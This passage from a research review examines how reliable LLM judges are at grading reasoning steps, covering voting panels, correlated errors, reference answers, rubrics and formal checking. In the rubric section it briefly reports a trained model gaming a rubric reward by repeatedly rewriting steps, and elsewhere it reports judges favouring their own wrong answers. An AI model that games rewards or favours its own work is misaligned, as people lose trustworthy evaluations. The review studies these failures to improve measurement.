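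*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) includes a much larger check. The paper studies how to stop a model from learning a bad trait, such as an "evil" persona, from its training data. GPT-4.1-mini scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence, which here means that the response is well formed and fits the question. Llama 3.3 70B then rescored 192,000 responses. Of the 5,005 pairs of experimental conditions that differed clearly under GPT-4.1-mini, Llama's scores put 4,984 in the same order and significantly reversed none.

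Those orderings are for trait scores. On coherence, GPT-4.1-mini scored 3.83% of responses in the "evil" experiments below 50, and Llama scored 9.09% of them that low. In a smaller test, five judge configurations scored the same responses, and the share below 50 ranged from 0.03% to 7.16%. The judges' average coherence scores for each condition still correlated at 0.93. Grant and colleagues therefore compare coherence scores only when they come from the same judge.

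Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, found a similar pattern for another meaning of coherence, whether an argument is faithful to the values a model was told to represent. A second judge's scores correlated strongly with the first's, but Sela warns that the absolute levels may differ.

### Keeping the judge and rewording the prompt

Rewording the prompt can also change a score, even with the same judge. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items from datasets with human labels. The items cover four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two replies. The judges received each item with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision.

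Some judges change their verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers ran each wording twice and calculated:

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

If a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time with the same wording but only 80% of the time across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 15 percentage points. This difference can be misleadingly small for an erratic judge. If a judge agrees with itself only 60% of the time with the same wording, its agreement can't fall much further, so it can look insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%.

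Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The drop was largest for coherence, at about three times that of the next most sensitive task. Coherence's five-point scale may explain part of this difference, since it offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two options, but coherence still had the largest drop when the researchers reduced its scale to two values. Of the 16 judges consistent enough to compare on all four tasks, 14 lost the most agreement on coherence. Larger models were not reliably more stable than smaller ones from the same family.

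These ratings measure how coherent a summary is, so they may not predict how wording affects a verdict on a mathematical step. They also measure stability, not accuracy. Still, two papers that use the same judge with different prompts can report different coherence for similar outputs, and a team that changes its judge and prompt together can't tell which change affected the score.

### Why disagreement can't show which judge is right

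In the invented self-grading example, model A gave its own steps a score of 0.80 and a different judge gave them 0.64. Only half of the steps were sound, so both scores were too high. But the same two scores could have other causes.

| True share of sound steps | Judge that reports 0.80 | Judge that reports 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | makes no errors | rejects 20% of sound steps |
| 0.64 | accepts 44% of flawed steps | makes no errors |
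| 0.50 | accepts 65% of flawed steps and rejects 5% of sound ones | accepts about a third of flawed steps and rejects 5% of sound ones |

The two scores are not evidence for one row over another, and their average, 0.72, is wrong in all three. Karumuri and colleagues likewise conclude that neither of their judges, whose scores differ by 0.16, can be treated as correct on coherence without a third judge or human labels.

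A third judge makes it possible to calculate the true score, but only under the strong assumption that the judges do better than chance and make independent errors. Two judges' verdicts sort the steps into four groups: both accept, both reject, only the first accepts, or only the second accepts. The shares of those groups add up to 1, so they give three independent numbers, which are too few to determine the true score and two error rates for each judge. Three judges produce eight groups, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. If the judges wrongly accept the same steps, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence that those steps are sound.

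A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges on four datasets with trusted labels, three of which consist of choices between two replies. On LLMBar, where the comparisons are deliberately misleading, replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 4-billion one raised accuracy from 0.463 to 0.617. But on PandaLM, also a comparison set, the 32-billion model did no better than the 1.7-billion one (0.769 against 0.779). Successive releases of the MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7, brought no reliable gain on any dataset. A different model came first on each of the three comparison sets, so the best judge for one kind of work may not be the best for another.

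### Fourteen judges and a vote

Jain and colleagues tested whether a panel of judges can make up for the leniency of its members. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged all of it. People labelled every piece of feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items in total, and found 7.6% invalid.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid items but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. The aim was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. That share ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across the six models, according to the human labels. The table shows each method's largest error across the six models, measured against those labels.

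| Method | Largest error, original verdicts | Largest error, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate single judge | 17.6 points | not reported |
| Majority vote (at least 8 of 14 accept) | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Veto (at least 4 of 14 reject) | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |

The 17.6-point error was an underestimate, although the judges were usually too lenient. People found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. A team that picked one judge from this mostly lenient group could therefore have gotten a score that was much too low.

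"Repair" means recovering missing verdicts. Verdicts were missing in 9.7% of cases because the judges' replies didn't match the required format, for example when a judge misquoted the feedback or invented a label such as "partially valid". Matching near-identical text recovered many of these verdicts and cut the missing share to 3.5%. Under the majority rule, a missing verdict had the same effect as a rejection, because an item needed eight acceptances to pass. Repair alone cut the majority vote's largest error by 10 points. The veto was less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counted only explicit rejections.

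A majority vote is more accurate than its individual judges when each of them is usually right, but these judges were usually wrong about invalid feedback. If three independent judges each accept 75% of flawed items, a majority of them accepts 84%, so voting makes the leniency worse. The 14-judge majority caught only 19.2% of the invalid items.

The veto works better because four rejections are enough to override ten acceptances, but it still caught only 30.9% of the invalid items. Its scores were close to the human ones largely because its errors cancelled out. Rejecting 4.5% of the valid items lowered the overall score by about 4.2 points, while accepting 69.1% of the invalid ones raised it by about 5.2. At the same error rates, a model whose feedback was half invalid would score 82%, which is 32 points too high.

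The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of rejections. They chose that number using the same six models they reported the error for, so the veto might do worse on a new model.

No other threshold would have solved the problem. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items, so even a single-vote veto could have caught at most 74% of them. It would also have rejected many valid items, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of those.

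### Learning from models with labels

Jain and colleagues' third method estimates the judges' error rates from models whose outputs people have already labelled, then uses those rates for new models. It fits the expected-score formula to all 196 combinations of responder and judge at once. The fit has 42 unknowns: the true share of valid feedback for each of the 14 responders, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the 14 judges. It penalises departures from the labelled data, most heavily for specificity.

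Without any labelled models, the method's largest error averaged 15.8 points. There are far more scores than unknowns, but the scores don't determine the overall share of valid feedback. If 90% of a responder's feedback is valid and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the expected score is 0.939. The expected score is the same if 95% of the feedback is valid and the judge's specificity is 0.46. If every responder had half as many invalid items and every judge's specificity were higher to match, all 196 expected scores would stay the same. Labels remove this ambiguity, but adding more judges doesn't.

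With labels for one model, the regression did about as well as the best vote. With labels for five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The paper describes this as a twofold improvement over the best panel, but that compares the regression's average error across six tests, each with one held-out model, with the veto's largest error on any of the six models, 2.8 points. The regression still appears to be better, because with four or more labelled models it beat the best vote whichever models the researchers chose to label.

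The six models were also similar to one another, which makes the task easier. Estimating the sixth model's share by averaging the human-labelled shares of the other five, without any judge, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The judges' verdicts and the regression together roughly halve that error.

The regression assumes that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every responder, but the veto results suggest that this was only roughly true here. At its overall error rates, the veto would have overstated the quality of GPT-4's feedback, the weakest of the six, by 5.4 points. The veto's largest reported error on any model was 2.8 points, so the panel's error rates on GPT-4's feedback probably differed from its overall rates. Fiedler's study showed that a correction can fail badly when such differences are large.

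### Three judges with independent or shared mistakes

A panel of three judges can accept a step when at least two of them do. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of sound steps and 30% of flawed ones, as in the running example. If their errors are independent, all three accept a flawed step with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and exactly two accept it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189. The panel's false-positive rate is the sum, 0.216. By the same calculation, its sensitivity is 0.972, up from 0.90 for a single judge.

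Now suppose that 20 of every 100 flawed steps contain a mistake that all the judges overlook. Each judge independently accepts one in eight of the other 80, or 10 steps. Every judge still accepts 30 of the 100 flawed steps, so tests of the individual judges would show no change, but the panel's results would differ.

| Rule for accepting a step | Flawed steps accepted, independent errors | Flawed steps accepted, 20 shared mistakes |
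|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| At least two of three accept | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| At least five of nine accept | 9.9 | 20.2 |
| All three accept | 2.7 | 20.2 |

More judges or a stricter rule can make false positives rare when the judges' errors are independent, but neither can bring the number of false positives below 20 when the judges share mistakes. Requiring all three judges to accept a step also rejects sound steps, and if the judges' false alarms are independent, the panel passes only 73% of the sound ones.

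Even a panel with independent errors may not reduce an inflated score. On the running set of 60 sound and 40 flawed steps, the true score is 0.60, but one judge gives an average score of 0.66 and the three-judge majority gives 0.67. The majority vote lowers the share of wrong verdicts from 18% to 10%, but the score rises slightly because the vote removes most of the false alarms that had been offsetting the false positives.

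Jain and colleagues' panel shows how strongly judges' mistakes can overlap. If 14 judges each had a specificity of 0.25 and their errors were independent, all of them would miss the same flaw less than 2% of the time, but in the study this happened 26% of the time. If these independent judges also had a sensitivity of 0.96, a four-vote veto would catch about 48% of invalid items and pass 99.8% of valid ones. The actual veto caught 30.9% and passed 95.5%, so shared errors probably made it less accurate on both kinds of item.

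Unlike a vote, the average of the judges' scores can't be more lenient in expectation than the most lenient judge. Its bias is the average of the judges' biases, whether or not their errors are independent. Jain and colleagues found this simple average surprisingly accurate, but still too high because most of the judges were too lenient.

### Repeated votes and mixed panels

The simplest panel is one judge that grades each item several times. Yang and colleagues tested this with settings that let the judge's replies vary, and measured how strongly the errors in each model's repeated votes were correlated. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. These errors were wrong choices between two replies, so the figures don't measure false positives on reasoning steps.

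A common approximation gives the number of independent judges that K correlated judges are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = K / [1 + (K − 1) × ρ]

Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.3. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. If its votes had been independent, using five would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43, because majority voting then makes a judge less accurate if it is wrong more than half the time. Across all the single-model panels on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.078, compared with 0.008 for a beta-binomial model that allowed for the correlation.

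Panels of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent when all the judges receive the same prompt. Mixing can still be much better than repeating one judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.21 between different judges. At that correlation, a large panel can be equivalent to up to 4.8 independent judges, compared with about 1.05 at a correlation of 0.95.

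Letting judges debate gave larger changes than voting did. When Yang and colleagues paired a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with the much stronger GLM-5.1 for up to three rounds of rebuttal, the final accuracy was 0.897, no better than the 0.900 GLM-5.1 scored on its own. Pairs of strong judges and pairs from the same family gained between 0.005 and 0.050. Some of the changes may not come from the arguments, because the program recorded a vote for reply A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first-round verdict. The researchers didn't keep the logs that would show how often this happened.

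A panel of judges from several developers can dilute one judge's unusual strictness or leniency, outvote its random errors and limit its preference for its own work. It can't remove mistakes that models from different developers share, such as the wrong answers Kim, Garg and colleagues found. A grading prompt that tells every judge to ignore doubtful errors will also make the whole panel lenient. Jain and colleagues used judges from five developers, and every judge missed the same quarter of the invalid feedback.

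Researchers choosing a panel of judges need to know how often its members accept the same flawed steps. They can measure this only on steps already known to be flawed, because unanimous acceptance doesn't show whether a step is sound.

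## Changing what the judge sees and checking steps by other means

Adding judges doesn't remove mistakes they all make, but researchers can also change what a judge reads before it grades a step, or have a program check the step instead. Each change reduces one cause of false positives and leaves others in place, so the right choice depends on why the judge accepts flawed steps.

### Hiding the later steps

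A judge that reads a whole solution knows how it ends, and a right answer may lead it to excuse a wrong step along the way. Do and colleagues propose causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE) to prevent this. The judge grades step k for one quality, such as coherence, after reading only the question and the earlier steps:

verdict on step k = Eval(step k | question, steps 1 to k − 1)

In the tank problem, the judge would grade "2 + 2 = 4" without seeing that the solution ends with the right answer. But it could still work out that the tank loses 4 litres and accept the step because the number is right. CaSE therefore targets errors that later text hides, but misses those the judge excuses by using its own knowledge. The judge also can't notice when a step conflicts with the next line, because it doesn't see that line.

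Do and colleagues tested CaSE on their set of 100 solutions to grade-school math problems (MRa-GSM8K) and a similar set of 100 for harder problems (MRa-MATH). Three experts labelled each set. In the comparison condition, the judge read the whole solution and the researchers sampled its judgment eight times. The table gives the macro-F1 for coherence.

| Judge | GSM8K set, whole solution | GSM8K set, CaSE | MATH set, whole solution | MATH set, CaSE |
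|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.498 | 0.611 | 0.471 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.627 | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.763 | 0.762 | 0.700 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.736 | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.710 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| GPT-4o | 0.759 | 0.772 | 0.695 | 0.696 |

The smallest judge improved a lot, but GPT-4o barely changed, and its accuracy on coherence fell slightly, from 0.912 to 0.903 on the first set and from 0.838 to 0.836 on the second. Every solution in the MATH set reaches the right answer, so hindsight should distort judgments the most there.

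Do and colleagues argue that reading the whole solution can inflate perceived coherence. The GPT-4o results give that claim little support, but they don't refute it, because F1 doesn't show whether a judge's errors are false positives (flawed steps accepted) or false alarms (sound steps rejected). The gains for small judges are also inconclusive, because CaSE both hides the later steps and asks about one step at a time, and a small model may find the shorter task easier. A direct test would ask for one verdict per call, with and without the later steps, and compare how many flawed steps the judge accepts.

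GPT-4o improved much more at judging whether steps were correct. On the MATH set, its accuracy rose from 0.821 in the whole-solution condition to 0.922 under CaSE, but its macro-F1 rose only from 0.798 to 0.820. If both measures have their usual meaning, the rarer label must cover at least 24% of steps in the first condition and at most 16% in the second. The two conditions may therefore not have used the same steps or labels, so removing hindsight might not explain the ten-point gain in accuracy.

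Hiding later steps also does nothing about mistakes that the judge shares with the responder. Do and colleagues used CaSE, with a Qwen model as the judge, to score another Qwen model, QwQ-32B. When they prompted QwQ-32B to make every step relevant and coherent, the share of its solutions that the judge rated coherent rose from 73.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME competition but fell from 90.0% to 86.7% on the 2025 competition. Each year's set has 30 problems, so these are changes of three solutions in 2024 and one in 2025.

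### Giving the judge a reference solution

A judge that can't solve a problem may accept a wrong solution because it has no better answer for comparison. Giving the judge a trusted reference answer is meant to prevent that error. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested references on 1,200 responses from six models. Most of the questions came from a new set of 160 written by finance professionals, and the rest were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three people graded each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

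Each judge graded the responses with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges' grades and the human grades, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Self-written reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
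| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions the judges had answered incorrectly, they agreed poorly with people until they received a human reference. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, so it is safer to compare values within a row than between rows.

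A self-written reference helps little where the judge most needs it, because it contains the judge's own mistake. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges had a higher average false-positive rate on their own responses than on other models', whatever kind of reference they received. The gap was particularly large with a self-written reference or none. A human reference narrowed the gap and lowered both kinds of error.

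A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues changed the answers in the human references to wrong ones but kept the style. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. It was 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question, so the judges seem to have ignored irrelevant text but followed plausible errors. The wrong references mostly caused false alarms. They would cause false positives only when a response made the same mistake as the reference.

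The researchers checked 40 of MT-Bench's published GPT-4-written references and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. But people don't have to write every reference from scratch. GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed gave a kappa of 0.61, against 0.69 for human-written references, and the confidence intervals overlap.

Some judges also fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they have learned. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and told judges to grade by them. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The largest drops came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Detailed instructions,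 worked examples and requests for reasoning didn't solve the problem.

A judge may be right to overrule a false reference, but if it overrules a true one, it will keep its mistaken belief. The finance results suggest that judges overrule true references less often, since true references with full reasoning greatly improved GPT-4o's grading of questions it had answered wrongly. Lee and colleagues also found smaller drops when the false answer was plausible.

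None of these tests graded individual steps. A reference helps a judge of coherence spot a wrong result or notice what a solution left out, but the judge may also assume the solution contains the missing reasoning. In *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini 3 Pro had a reference solution and still gave full marks to the student who skipped the algebra. A judge may also reject a sound solution because it uses a different method from the reference.

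### Using a rubric for each problem

A problem-specific rubric directs the judge to mistakes it might not otherwise look for. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, generated rubrics for 16,000 mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers separated them by whether the final answer was right. GPT-5 then compared the two groups and listed good practices, known pitfalls and optional extras. The judge links each rubric item to a particular step.

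This method finds mistakes that lead to wrong answers, but it can miss those that don't, because a solution with a flawed step and a right answer goes into the "correct" group. Such solutions are common. When Xie and colleagues had the steps of 1,000 solutions from a smaller model judged individually, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were marked wrong. Half of those solutions had at least one step marked wrong.

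Rubrics can also reward solutions that only look careful. In one comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a model on a single rubric score for each whole response. On AIME 2025 problems, the model repeatedly rewrote and rechecked earlier steps in 48.1% of its solutions, often without finishing. Scoring each step and keeping the rubric reward separate from the reward for a correct answer cut this to 26.5%. A benchmark that gives credit for "verifies the result" could have the same weakness, so each rubric item should name the inference the solution must justify.

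### Hiding who wrote the response

A blind evaluation should remove model names and start each grading call in a new conversation. This keeps labels from influencing the judge, but the text itself may still reveal which model wrote it. Chae and colleagues found that a simple classifier was right 50.7% of the time when identifying which of ten models had chosen a set of story elements, compared with 10% by chance, even though every model chose from the same ready-made sentences.

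In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to make a judge's own writing harder for it to recognise. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave reasons. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and the judge compared that answer with another model's. The important cases are those where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

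| Judge | Chose the other model's right answer, original wording | Chose it after two synonyms | Recognised its own answers, original wording | Recognised them after two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

All four judges improved, but three still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Some of those choices are ordinary judging errors rather than favouritism. Mistral-Small-24B improved the most even though it almost never recognised its own answers, so reduced recognition may not fully explain the improvement.

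Thirty people compared 500 answers with and without the synonyms and found no difference in quality. Five people judged each pair. The same edits affected LLM judges less when they were comparing two other models' answers.

Reducing a judge's bias toward its own answers can also make it reject some that are correct. Across all cases with exactly one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4%, but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

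Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more, although Mahbub and Feng had expected a complete rewrite to work better. They attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once style no longer separates the two. Hiding authorship can therefore reduce a preference for familiar wording, but self-grading remains circular because the judge still favours answers that match its own beliefs.

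These experiments compared pairs of answers, but a judge that grades one step at a time has no other answer to choose. Rewording a mathematical step is also riskier than rewording a reason about a story. Changing "some" to "any" can make a sound step false, and a model that rewrites a flawed step may correct it. Using a judge from a different model family avoids these risks, and Mahbub and Feng recommend not letting a model judge its own work.

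### Translating steps for a program

Researchers can have an LLM translate a reasoning step into code or formal logic and let a program check the translation, instead of asking an LLM whether the step follows. The formal language is often Lean 4, whose compiler accepts a proof only if every inference in it is valid. This removes the judge's errors in logic. But the program checks only the translation, so it will accept a flawed step if the LLM fixed the flaw while translating.

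Step 2 of the tank solution adds the leak rate to the number of hours. Whether a program rejects that step depends on how the translator writes it down.

| Translation of step 2 | Program's verdict |
|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | accepts, because the arithmetic is true |
| loss = rate × hours = 2 × 2 = 4 | accepts, because the translator has corrected the method |
| loss in the first hour + loss in the second = 2 + 2 = 4 | accepts, because the translator has found a sound reading |
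| for any rate r and time t, loss = r + t | rejects, because the rule fails for 2 litres an hour over 3 hours |

Only the last translation preserves the mistake. A calculator check would catch "2 + 2 = 5" but miss the wrong method in the original step.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) treats this as testable. If researchers insert an error into a written proof, the Lean version should contain the same error rather than silently correct it. The whole system can catch at most the share of planted errors that survive translation. If 85 of 100 survive and the translator repairs the other 15, even a perfect checker will accept those 15, a false-positive rate of 15%.

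Such repairs seem to have been rare in *LogicGraph*, but its proofs came from artificial puzzles in which each step named its premises. The translator has to interpret more when a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose.

Translation errors can raise or lower a score. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists wrong connectives, negations and quantifiers, plus fabrication, omission and contradiction when several statements are translated together. An invented premise can make a flawed step pass, while an omitted one can make a sound step fail. Contradictory premises are worse because they imply every conclusion in standard logic, so every later step would pass.

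A translation error can also cause a rejection. *LeanTutor* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, translates one step at a time and adds it to the steps it has already translated. It treats most compiler errors as student mistakes, though the paper acknowledges that the translation may be the cause. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which checks reasoning about computer programs, describes both false positives and false alarms from its translator, so the researchers inspected every translated step by hand. Their method also doesn't check the structure of the proof, so it could pass each step of an argument that leaves out a case.

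Repeated attempts increase the risk of a silent correction. *ProofBridge* (2025) has an LLM revise a formal proof when Lean rejects it. This is useful if the aim is a working proof, but in grading, each revision gives the LLM another chance to fix the responder's mistake. If the translator repairs a flawed step 10% of the time and the system allows five independent attempts, the step passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. *ProofBridge* also uses an LLM judge to compare the formal theorem with the original, but that comparison doesn't cover the steps of the proof.

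The theorem also needs checking, because a model that proves an easier version of the problem still gets full credit. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal problems that were much easier than the originals. *MathAdv* (2026) uses compiler errors to correct the syntax of its translated problems, then has a second LLM and a human expert check the meaning. A similar rule for graded steps would allow syntax repairs but require a person to check a sample of accepted translations against the original wording.

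### A worked protocol for one benchmark

Suppose a team wants a coherence score for one model's solutions to 500 math problems, about 5,000 steps in all. The numbers below are invented.

The team first settles on the script that divides solutions into steps and writes down the criterion for judging them. A step passes if it follows from the question and the earlier steps without the reader having to supply an inference. Because people disagree about how much a writer may leave unsaid, the instructions include examples of acceptable and unacceptable gaps.

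The team tests several candidate judges from developers other than the responder's. It gives each one the question, the earlier steps and the step under review, without model names. The team chooses the judge with the highest sensitivity plus specificity on a small pilot set, then keeps its model version and prompt unchanged. It doesn't reuse the pilot items later, because the chosen judge may have scored well on them by chance.

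Next, two people select 200 sound steps, and the team plants an error in a copy of each, with 50 errors of each kind. The same two people confirm that each altered step no longer follows. The judge then grades all 400 steps in random order, with the 200 originals serving as controls.

| Item | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| Changed number or operator | 2 of 50 |
| Earlier step deleted, leaving a gap | 16 of 50 |
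| Required condition dropped | 11 of 50 |
| False claim in words | 7 of 50 |
| All planted errors | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Sound controls | 190 of 200 (95%) |

The planted errors show which kinds of flaw the judge misses, in this case mainly gaps. Measuring how often it misses the responder's own mistakes still requires a human audit.

The judge accepts 4,500 of the 5,000 real steps, a score of 0.90. People then label 300 randomly chosen accepted steps and 100 randomly chosen rejected ones, without seeing the verdicts. They find that 24 of the accepted steps are flawed and 40 of the rejected steps are sound. Weighting each group by its share of all steps gives:

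audited score = 0.90 × 276/300 + 0.10 × 40/100 = 0.868

The 95% margin is about ±0.03 if the steps are independent. Labelling 400 random steps and ignoring the judge would give almost the same margin, which is consistent with the limit Dorner and colleagues proved. The audit is still worthwhile because comparing the labels with the verdicts also shows how often the judge accepts the responder's flawed steps.

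The judge's false-positive rate is the share of flawed steps it accepted, which is different from the 8% of accepted steps that are flawed. Scaled up to all 5,000 steps, the audit results imply that the judge accepted 360 flawed steps and rejected 300, so its false-positive rate is 360/660, or 55%, three times the rate on planted errors. If the team had used the planted errors and sound controls to correct the score, it would have got (0.90 − 0.18)/(0.95 − 0.18) = 0.935, which is further from the audited score than the raw 0.90.

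An audit can't find flaws that the labellers overlook. The team can estimate how many they miss by mixing some of the planted gaps into the steps they label. It can also reuse the 400 audited steps to test other changes without collecting more labels. The same judge can grade them again with the later steps visible or with a verified reference, and the responder can grade them to measure the effect of self-grading. These comparisons need the same weighting as the audited score, because rejected steps are overrepresented in the sample.

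The team would then publish these figures:

| Figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 0.90 |
| Audited score, with 95% interval | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| False-positive rate on the responder's own steps | 55% ± 10 points |
| False-alarm rate on the responder's own steps | 5% |
| Planted errors accepted, by kind | 4%, 32%, 22% and 14% |
| Sound controls rejected | 5% |
| Planted gaps that the labellers missed | count and total |
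| Verdicts the script couldn't read | count, and how the score treats them |

The team would release the judge's version, the full prompt, the step-splitting script and the labelled steps alongside the figures. If the benchmark later adds another responder, the team can reuse the planted errors and controls but needs to audit the new responder's steps.
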